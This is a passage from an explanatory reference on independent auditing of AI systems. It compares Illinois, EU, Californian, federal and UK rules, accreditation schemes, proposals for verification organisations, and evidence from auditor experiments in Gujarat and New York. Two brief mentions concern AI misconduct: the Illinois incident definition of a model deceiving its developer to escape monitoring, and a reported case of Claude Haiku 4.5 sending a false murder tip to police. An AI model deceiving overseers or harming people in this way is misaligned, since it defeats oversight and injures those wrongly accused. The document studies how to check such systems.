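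The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it may become outdated. A company that learned to train equally capable models with less computing could fall outside the law even though its models were no safer.

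The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety framework requirements. Each developer writes its own framework but must cover ten topics, including how it tests for dangerous abilities, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model. The law sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a developer could get a clean report by following an undemanding framework. The audit therefore provides process evidence, and the report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls. The audit is still useful because an outsider may now notice if a company breaks its own published rules.

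The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experts in the safety of such models. It gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. However, the developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies. These limits protect secrets, but they make it hard for auditors to check a long chain of evidence or to go back and find their own mistakes, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to do.

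Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe what it removed and why. The law entitles the two state offices to see the report on request, but again with redactions. The state may therefore have to judge whether a company has removed something important without seeing what it removed.

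A large developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is trivial. A public finding that a company ignored its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

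Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. That is much faster than the EU's usual 15 days, but Illinois defines these incidents narrowly. They include harm on a catastrophic scale; stolen weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police would have fallen far below these thresholds.

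### California and Virginia: rules for the auditors

California and Virginia focused first on AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new Californian laws. SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. According to the coalition's description, neither law requires companies to have an audit.

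The coalition is an advocacy group that testified for the Californian bills and commented on the wording of the Illinois one, so it naturally sees the three states' laws as parts of a single plan. They do fit together, since Illinois creates demand for auditors and California is deciding who should qualify as one. But registration doesn't guarantee that an auditor is good. A ban on unregistered audits could also do harm if the law defined an audit broadly enough to cover the work of university researchers and journalists, who have found many of the faults described in this reference.

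Virginia's HB 797 only calls for the legislature's commission on technology and science to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation. The coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### Federal agreements without penalties

The federal measures of 2026 also focus on the companies that build frontier models. They are testing agreements in May, an executive order in June and a White House accord on 29 September. The accord itself has no penalties, though a developer that broke its terms would risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

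Governments can set up voluntary arrangements quickly, and a developer may show more to a tester it has invited than to one it expects to face in court. But these arrangements are weakest when the results are bad, because that is when a developer has the most to gain by delaying or withdrawing. An outsider who learns that a company took part in federal testing can't tell what it would have done if the test had gone badly.

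Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's law if the state has designated that federal text. To qualify, the text must require incident reports and independent audits at least roughly equivalent to those Illinois requires.

### Duties on uses and duties on developers

The European duties depend on what a system is used for, while the American measures depend on who trained the model. Suppose a small firm builds a CV-screening tool on a frontier model and sells it in Lyon and Chicago. In Lyon, the tool will be high-risk because it filters job applications. The firm will have to assess the tool, monitor it and report any serious incident, and the model's supplier will have to agree in writing to give the firm the information and technical access it needs. In Illinois, an auditor will examine whether the model's developer manages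 the risk of catastrophes, but the audit will not cover the small firm or its tool.

The table compares who examines what under the EU and Illinois rules.

| Rule | Who tests or checks | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, seven of the eight listed areas | The provider | Before release, and again after a substantial modification | Authorities on request; in most areas the public sees a database entry |
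| EU, biometrics without full use of standards | A notified body, or the market surveillance authority for police, immigration and asylum systems | As above, with a certificate that lasts at most four years | The provider and the authorities; other notified bodies learn of refusals |
| EU, AI in products | Usually a notified body; the manufacturer where the product law allows it | Before sale, with a certificate that lasts at most five years | The manufacturer and the authorities |
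| EU, monitoring and incidents | The provider, with information from deployers | Throughout use; reports within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest cases | National authorities, which notify the Commission of serious incidents |
| Illinois, large frontier developers | An independent auditor that the developer hires | Every year from 2028 | The public and the state, in redacted form |

Neither approach ensures independent testing of the tool that rejected an applicant. The EU regulates the tool but mostly relies on its maker to check it. Illinois requires an outside audit, but of a different company and for a different kind of risk. Illinois does give the public more access, since anyone will be able to read at least part of the audit report, while a European provider can limit disclosure of its test scores to the authorities.

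The split has practical reasons. Only a handful of companies train models on the scale that Illinois covers, so a small number of auditors could examine them all, and monitoring could not undo a catastrophe that killed dozens of people. Hiring tools are far more numerous, and each one does less damage. But biased tools are harming identifiable people now, and that harm is much easier to measure than the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. Calculating a selection-rate ratio takes a spreadsheet and enough applications. A legislature that wanted independent evidence at the lowest cost would do well to start with hiring tools.

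### Cost, delay and too few assessors

Companies object to the cost of outside testing, and the seriousness of that objection depends on the size of the firm. The most basic audit in the scheme for frontier developers described earlier would cost at most 0.12% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, the Illinois threshold. A small hiring-software firm could not afford the same audit, but its tool needs a much smaller test, so this is a weak argument against outside testing in general. The EU has partly addressed the objection by letting small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, file simplified documentation, which notified bodies must accept.

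Providers also say that outside assessment would keep useful systems off the market, and sometimes it would, leaving people who could have benefited to go without them. For listed uses, the Act lets an authority allow a system onto the market for a limited time before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. The provider can also plan changes in advance, so that not every update requires a new assessment. Illinois avoids the problem by auditing the company once a year instead of approving each model. However, a developer may release several models between audits, and the auditor will then be reviewing decisions it can no longer affect.

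The shortage of assessors is the hardest objection to answer, and the EU partly conceded it by postponing its rules. But some of the shortage comes from imposing a requirement on every system at once. Suppose 1,000 hiring tools each needed three weeks of work from an assessment team, and each team worked 45 weeks a year. Certifying them all in one year would take about 67 teams. If certificates lasted four years and the law spread the first deadlines over those four years, about 17 teams would be enough, plus a few more for tools that changed substantially between certifications.

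A legislature that waits for enough assessors before requiring assessments may wait a long time, because few firms will train staff for work that nobody has to buy. Setting a fixed date well in advance gives firms a reason to start training, but only if they believe the date will hold. After the 2026 postponement, a European testing firm deciding whether to hire for December 2027 has to consider that the date may move again.

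Large developers also complain about having to follow many different state laws. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. A single federal law would be simpler for everyone, including auditors, who could learn one set of rules. But the federal accord has no penalties, so eliminating the state laws now to make the rules uniform would also eliminate the only yearly independent audit that any of these American measures requires.

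## Which institutions could do the testing, and who checks them?

Laws that require outside assessment depend on assessors who are competent and willing to report bad results. Product certifiers, government institutes, accounting and security firms, non-profit evaluators, and hospital and university laboratories already do some of this work. US legislators have also taken up a newer idea, the licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

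### Six candidates

| Institution | Power to obtain access | Income | Technical skill | Capacity | Liability for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product certifiers and notified bodies | Can refuse a certificate; the AI Act entitles notified bodies to training and test data | Fees from the provider | Strong on products, newer to learned models | Large firms, but few with AI designations | Contract and negligence law; notified bodies need insurance unless the state takes on the liability |
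| Government institutes | None over unreleased models in Britain; mainly agreements in the US | Taxes | Strong on general-purpose models | A few dozen models so far | Hard to sue; they answer to ministers |
| Accounting and security firms | Whatever the contract allows | Fees from the examined firm | Strong on records and controls, uneven on testing models | The most staff | Contract and professional rules, often with a cap |
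| Non-profit evaluators | By invitation | Mostly donations and grants | Very strong on AI agents | Small teams | Few assets to pay damages |
| Hospital and university laboratories | None over the provider, but hospitals hold their own records | Research grants and hospital budgets | Strong on outcomes and statistics | Occasional studies | Rarely liable to readers of a published study |
| IVOs | Whatever the law that creates them grants | Fees or a shared fund | Unproven | Almost none yet | In dispute |

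Legal power matters most when a provider would rather avoid a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but it cannot compel a company to share one. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes its work as voluntary collaboration with developers and puts the number of models tested since November 2023 at more than 30. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The following month the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money will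 pay for more testing but gives AISI no right to a model. (Permission is unnecessary when a developer publishes its weights. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone could download.)

A product certifier has more leverage, because a provider that needs its certificate has to cooperate. The value of the certificate then depends on the certifier's criteria. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a scheme that the certifier CertX worked on with university researchers. They analysed 38 standards, laws and guidance documents and identified 95 technical methods for assessing models. The version they describe sets 62 objectives for human oversight and 36 for reliability, but it does not yet cover fairness. A hiring tool could therefore meet every objective without anyone comparing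 its selection rates for women and men.

Accounting and security firms could supply the most people. In September 2026, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture agreed to set up an evaluation practice whose staff would work inside Anthropic. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that tensions have already arisen over publishing the findings of such embedded evaluators. METR has deeper expertise in AI agents and took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but it could spare only two researchers for it.

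The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model needed little from Epic, because their hospital already had the model's scores and the patients' records. This made them better placed than any certifier to judge whether the model worked there. But a hospital can test only the tools it runs, usually after it has bought them, and nobody has to repeat the study after an update.

Which of these institutions should do the testing depends on the claim. A certifier can check a lift controller before sale, and a government institute can run the secret tests needed to find out whether a model helps people build weapons. The biggest gap is in testing hiring and credit tools. Hospitals have research departments that can test medical software, but the supermarkets and small lenders that use these tools usually have nothing similar.

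### Who recognises the tester

In most places, anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, so buyers need a way to tell good auditors from bad ones. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Brown would build accreditation before any other part of the system.

Older industries have a chain of recognition that AI testing could join:

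1. A government recognises a national accreditation body. In Britain this is the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS). Accreditation bodies in different countries also review one another, so that each can accept the other's work.
2. The accreditation body examines a laboratory or certifier against the international standard for its type of work, and returns at intervals to check again.
3. The laboratory or certifier examines the product or the firm.

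EU notified bodies have an extra link. A national authority designates them and may rely on the accreditation body to assess them first.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Competence, impartiality and valid results | Whether the product is good enough |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | Competent, consistent and impartial certification | Whether the product criteria are demanding |
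| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors that certify AI management systems | Competence to audit how a firm manages its AI | How any particular system performs |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisers of proficiency tests | Fair tests of laboratories' skill | Whether the laboratories work as carefully on ordinary jobs |

Accreditation covers only the activities listed on a testing body's accreditation schedule. A laboratory's accreditation for testing the electrical safety of scanners is no evidence that it can test the software that reads the scans, and a buyer who sees only the accreditation logo may not realise this.

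A competent laboratory can also use a bad method, such as Epic's original definition of sepsis. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate their methods for the intended use, but many AI questions have no agreed method to compare against. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the Kalkar paper and heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to help clients define what "good" means in every job. An accreditation body can check that such an evaluator keeps careful records, but it can't yet judge whether the evaluator has chosen the right test.

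Kalkar and colleagues borrow two remedies from forensic science. One is to review the scientific evidence for each method. The other is to slip test cases with known answers into an evaluator's ordinary work, so that the evaluator doesn't know when to be especially careful. They also want an oversight body to re-examine a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes evaluations, and evaluations that prompted credible complaints.

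Random checks alone would have to be frequent to catch deficient work. Suppose an evaluator does 40 jobs a year and four are badly deficient. An oversight body that rechecks two of the 40 at random has only a 19% chance of picking at least one deficient job. If it rechecks ten, the chance is 70%, but it then needs a quarter as much testing capacity as the evaluator.

### What a management-system certificate leaves out

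The certificate that AI companies can most easily obtain today is for their AI management system, under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews that an organisation uses to control its AI work. An auditor from a certification body interviews staff, samples records and checks that the firm follows its own procedures. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors.

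In January 2025, Anthropic announced that Schellman, a US security assessor, had certified its management system under ISO/IEC 42001. Eighteen months later, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Schellman had audited how the company managed risk, and Haiku 4.5 did not exist at the time, so the certificate was no guarantee against such an incident.

The firm that makes the supermarket's CV-screening tool could hold the same certificate. From it, the supermarket would learn that somebody at the firm is responsible for bias, and that the firm has assessed the risk and reviews the results. The supermarket would still need to find out the tool's selection-rate ratio, whether version 3.2 is better than version 3.1, and whether the tool suits shop-floor jobs. The certificate might not even cover that product. It still has some value, because a firm with no such procedures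 would be unlikely to notice a biased tool, but a buyer who wants to know how the tool performs needs a test report.

### A trial of outside assurance

An assessment could combine the two kinds of evidence by examining both the organisation and what its system does. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), a team at Carnegie Mellon University, designed and tried out such a procedure in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. It has four steps:

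1. The assessor finds the people who lead, design, develop, deploy and use the system, and those it affects.
2. The assessor interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from the original idea to monitoring, and collects data, code, models and documents.
3. A scoring grid rates each part of the work as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading", with separate ratings for how people did it and how it turned out.
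4. The assessor writes a report with recommendations and gives the whole system one of four grades. One of these means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

The researchers tried this on two systems. One was a tool for labeling business documents that a large private firm had built and already abandoned. The other was a tool to help allocate housing assistance that a public agency was testing. The researchers interviewed four people about the first tool and seven about the second. They also gave six experts in auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

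The interviews uncovered problems that a test of the software would have missed. Leaders at the private firm had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, an employee who would use the tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Both projects had lost staff who knew why earlier teams had made certain choices. The researchers conclude that a firm with a limited budget may gain most from an outside assessment at the start, when abandoning a bad idea costs little.

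The experts generally found the framework clear and thorough, but they disagreed about how easily assessors could make mistakes with it. One thought it too high-level. Another, a lawyer at a car company, could not "fathom" any employer they had worked for agreeing to a third-party assessment.

This is encouraging evidence about the interviews, but the study provides very little about the rest of the procedure. The researchers collected no data, performance figures or documentation from either system, and they interviewed nobody seeking housing. An assessor with so little access would probably have to report it as inadequate under the framework's own grading scheme. The researchers also used what they learned from the document tool to design the scoring grid, so that case was not an independent test of the grid. The study does not show whether an assessor who followed the procedure would catch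 a biased or inaccurate system. Part of the funding came from a centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that could sell assessments of this kind.

### Three proposals for organising the work

If firms will not volunteer for assessment, somebody has to decide which systems need one, who carries it out and who pays. Kalkar and colleagues have the most detailed plan. They object that most American proposals for IVOs concentrate on catastrophes the largest models might cause, and want IVOs to examine ordinary uses too.

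Under their plan, lawmakers would decide which uses of AI IVOs cover. The criteria would include how severe and reversible the harm could be, how vulnerable the affected people are, whether those people can challenge a decision, and whether an existing regulator can already do the job. Because the use matters more than the model, a company that used one model both to screen applicants and to draft emails might need an IVO only for the screening.

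Every evaluation would have a boundary that defines what the finding applies to. For the supermarket's tool, the boundary might specify version 3.2, applications for shop-floor jobs, the input data, and recruiters who make the final decision. The finding would not apply to warehouse managers, another chain or version 3.3. The IVO would also have to list anything the evaluation left out.

Before testing, the IVO would record a plan stating its question, its methods and the evidence it needed. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access, and the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a provider could not pass by withholding information. When Michigan's auditor general asked for data on an algorithm at the state's unemployment agency, the agency depended on an outside developer and did not supply complete or timely data. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore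 oblige developers to share information with an IVO examining somebody else's product.

Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and its administrator would choose the IVO. Evaluators would compete first on the quality of their plans and then on price, and no payment would depend on the result. The next section examines whether auditors are more reliable when the companies that pay for them don't choose them.

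Checks would continue after release, with a new review when the system changed. This is sensible but could be very expensive. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If the 1,000 hiring tools in the last section's example each adopted every release and needed a full assessment each time, certifying them would take about 400 teams instead of 67. Repeating only the tests affected by a change would reduce the number of teams needed, but only if somebody could identify what had changed.

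The plan also needs many new institutions, including the IVOs, a body to designate them, a fund administrator, an arbitrator, certifiers for individual evaluators, and laboratories to validate methods. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that several of these do not exist and suggest phasing in the requirements. A country could start with one area, such as hiring, where the measurements are relatively simple.

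The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a simpler structure, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so Congress should make sure that agencies can at least oversee private auditors. But their argument also applies to the clearinghouse, because a president who can pressure a testing agency may also be able to pressure the body that picks the testers.

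Developers would choose whether to pay the clearinghouse's fees, which makes the scheme easier to start but less effective with reluctant companies. If ten developers could join and the three that expect to fail stay out, the clearinghouse will report only on the seven good ones and have no evidence about the systems that most need checking. Customers might become suspicious of companies that refuse, but only if enough good developers join.

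*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the US digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, is more concerned with how such schemes can go wrong. It warns that a badly built system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies better than the public. Its example is New York City's law on hiring tools, whose audits appear to cover too little to change employers' behaviour much. It also points out that many evaluators share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk with the staff of the companies they examine, as Kalkar and colleagues report. An evaluator with no financial stake in a company can therefore still overlook the same things as its engineers, and accreditation standards that cover only financial ties would miss this problem.

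### Has Britain kept its roadmap?

Britain has chosen to begin with professional certification for the individuals who assess AI and leave the accreditation of firms for later, according to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a law firm's summary of the government's plan. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) reports that the government considered three ways to raise quality. The plan itself, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, though independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of it.

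This order is practical because an accreditation body cannot assess firms until there is some agreement on what a competent assessor should know. But buyers will have no official list of reliable firms for some time.

The roadmap made four commitments, which techUK's *One year on* (2026) lists: a consortium to build a profession, a framework of skills, work on what information assessors need, and an innovation fund. Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister by July 2026, and the official website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the previous government. That label does not mean the new government has dropped it, and most of the evidence suggests that it has continued the work:

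- The consortium started in June 2026, shortly before the change. It is writing a voluntary code of ethics and the skills framework, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the professional body for computing, said in September that it was still leading the consortium for the government, as O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*.
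- OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the £11 million fund as active in late July.
- Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium, kept the AI brief in the new government, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services*.

The government has therefore kept the roadmap going, but the consortium's initial term is only one year. Renewing the consortium, or requiring public bodies to buy from assessors who meet its standards, would show firmer commitment. The code of ethics is voluntary, so an assessor who breaks it may lose only its mention on a website.

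Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to set requirements for firms that assess critical infrastructure, and UKAS to certify the firms that meet them. This would use the institute's expertise in an area where Britain does not depend on the goodwill of American companies. But they also want the institute to help British assurance firms win business. If it both set the requirements and promoted the firms that have to meet them, it would be under pressure to keep the requirements lax.

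### Proposers who would run the schemes

Many people who propose these schemes would gain money or influence from them. Chowdhury's company sells evaluations. Two of her co-authors organise a project that provides shared testing methods. Their paper presents this project as a model for the field, and the proposed fund would give grants for shared methods. But the paper would also forbid evaluators from selling advice to the companies they examine and stop companies from choosing their evaluators, and both rules could cost an established firm business.

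Fathom promotes IVOs, and the three practitioners it quotes on the need for accreditation, standards and insurance all work for companies that sell assurance or compliance services. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Fathom poll in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. Few respondents can have known much about a type of organisation that hardly existed, so the poll is better evidence that people like the idea of independent checks than that they want IVOs in particular.

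In Britain, the consortium includes BCS, which hopes the new profession will have registrations and certifications; the British Standards Institution, which sells certification; and UKAS, which charges for accreditation. The trade association techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group, so companies that buy or undergo assessments will have a say in the assessors' code of ethics. The growth forecasts deserve particular caution. The government's roadmap forecasts that the market will grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion in 2035, nearly nineteenfold, while techUK's technology director spoke of sixfold growth over the next decade. Cavanaugh and Camilleri forecast nearly £20 billion by 2030, five years earlier than the roadmap.

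Developers have interests too. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bill that Anthropic drafted would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill at least 50 people. Such a law would not address most harms from hiring, credit and medical tools.

The proposals can still be right despite these interests, and few people without experience of testing AI could design a good system for it. But legislators should be most sceptical of the parts of a proposal that create a market for its author, such as compulsory certificates or a short list of approved firms.

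### Should a pass protect a firm in court?

The most contentious reward for passing a check is protection from lawsuits. Connecticut has created a pilot in which up to five IVOs will assess AI systems, and companies that pass can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A law could go further and presume that a certified company took reasonable care, so an injured person would have to prove otherwise. It could also bar the lawsuit completely.

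Supporters argue that firms need a reason to submit to a voluntary check, and the car company lawyer in the Carnegie Mellon study suggests how reluctant they may be. Fathom adds that unclear rules make it hard for deployers to rely on an evaluation in their defence and for insurers to price the risk. A small firm that paid for a thorough test, fixed the problems the tester found and still caused an accident arguably deserves better treatment than a competitor that tested nothing.

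Opponents worry that legal protection removes a reason to fix faults. Suppose a provider knows of a fault that will cause £100,000 of harm and would cost £40,000 to repair. If the provider expects to pay for all the harm, it will repair the fault. If a certificate reduces the share of successful claims to 30%, it expects to pay only £30,000, which is less than the cost of the repair, so it leaves the fault alone. The loss then falls on patients or applicants who had no part in choosing the tester. The provider also has an incentive to look for the most lenient IVO, because a weak check would give the same legal protection as a strict one.

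Legal protection is also a poor incentive where lawsuits are already unlikely. A rejected job applicant usually cannot tell that a hiring tool was at fault, so the tool's maker may see little benefit in protection from lawsuits, whereas a maker of surgical robots has more reason to want it.

Chowdhury wants legal protection for independent evaluators. Fathom says that open-ended liability keeps firms out of the market, though it does not want to protect shoddy work. A discussion draft of a federal law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would make IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so an evaluator that carelessly missed an obvious fault would owe no damages. If the law also protected companies that had passed evaluation, a person injured by the fault might have nobody to sue.

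Kalkar and colleagues argue that an IVO's findings should be "evidence, not verdicts", which is close to Connecticut's approach. Treating findings as evidence seems the better compromise. A court could give a company credit for a recent, thorough evaluation of the version that caused the harm, and much less for an old certificate that covered a different use. It could also disregard a pass if the company had hidden a known fault from the evaluator. Companies would have less certainty than under a fixed rule, and courts would need experts who can explain what the evaluation covered. If evaluators faced ordinary liability for negligence and had to carry insurance, injured people would have a source of compensation, but insurers will need some record of evaluators' mistakes before they can set sensible premiums.

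## Can an auditor be trusted when the audited firm pays?

Illinois will let each large AI developer choose and pay its own auditor, and New York City already lets employers do this for hiring tools. An auditor with no shares in a client can still have a financial interest in the audit's result, because a client that dislikes a report can hire someone else next year. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Indian factories, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured the effects.

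### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

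- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

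The old system produced very unreliable reports. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. Re-tests put only 19% in that band and found 59% over the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were inventing safe numbers. The low prices also suggest this. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000.

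Across all pollutants, the share of readings that auditors in the old system reported as within the limit was 29 percentage points higher than the share found in re-tests. In the new system the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once were 18 points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants in the old system. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the experiment.

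The plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, since a bad report had serious consequences mainly for the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

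### What the experiment leaves open

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-tests, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Auditors could also still win customers through a reputation for leniency if they were not assigned to firms.

The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker because it depends on comparisons that the researchers did not randomise. The pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, while reports in the old system stayed flat. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-tested also became more accurate at plants in the old system, where they did not expect re-tests.

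The reform did not end false reporting. It ran for only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the people who re-test their work. Under both systems, about three in ten plants submitted no audit, and there were signs that these included especially dirty plants. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

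Gujarat has used software to assign environmental auditors at random across the state since 2015. J-PAL attributes this to the experiment but gives no new measurements of accuracy, so the statewide program is an adoption of the reform rather than a replication of the experiment. India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random and forbid them to take gifts or audit projects in which they have a financial interest, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But two law students point out in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* that a government official's findings can override the auditor's and that nobody has to publish the audit reports. An honest auditor may have little effect under those conditions.

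### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use a covered tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year. They must also publish the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

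In late 2023, 155 students searched for these documents from 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that, after checks and enquiries to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The sample came mainly from firms that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers across the city. Still, the law had clearly produced very few public audits. The law has three separate weaknesses, and changing who pays the auditor would do little to fix any of them.

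The audit has a narrow scope. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but doesn't have to cover age or disability, or check whether the tool picks people who can do the job. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to fix a tool that does badly. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and the published reports omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Employers that use the same vendor's tool may also pool their data, so a good result may hide a problem at one employer.

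**Employer discretion.** The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose the supermarket chain in the earlier examples hires in New York and says its recruiters give interviews more weight than the CV-screening tool's score. It needs no audit, but a rival that gives the same tool's score the most weight does. Outsiders cannot see how recruiters weigh a score, so they cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

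An employer that knows the law applies may still prefer to keep a bad result private. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below the federal 0.8 threshold, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though nobody outside the company knows why. These accounts fit the incentive to hide bad results, but they don't prove that employers are doing so. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If an employer puts its chance of being caught at 2%, the expected fine for a year is about $11,000, while publishing a bad ratio could help applicants win a much more expensive lawsuit.

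**Weak enforcement.** In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

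Some of the potential violations concerned whether auditors were independent. But the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the check could not have caught employers that had published none. *Null Compliance* had described the department as lacking the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's review found that it had this power and rarely used it.

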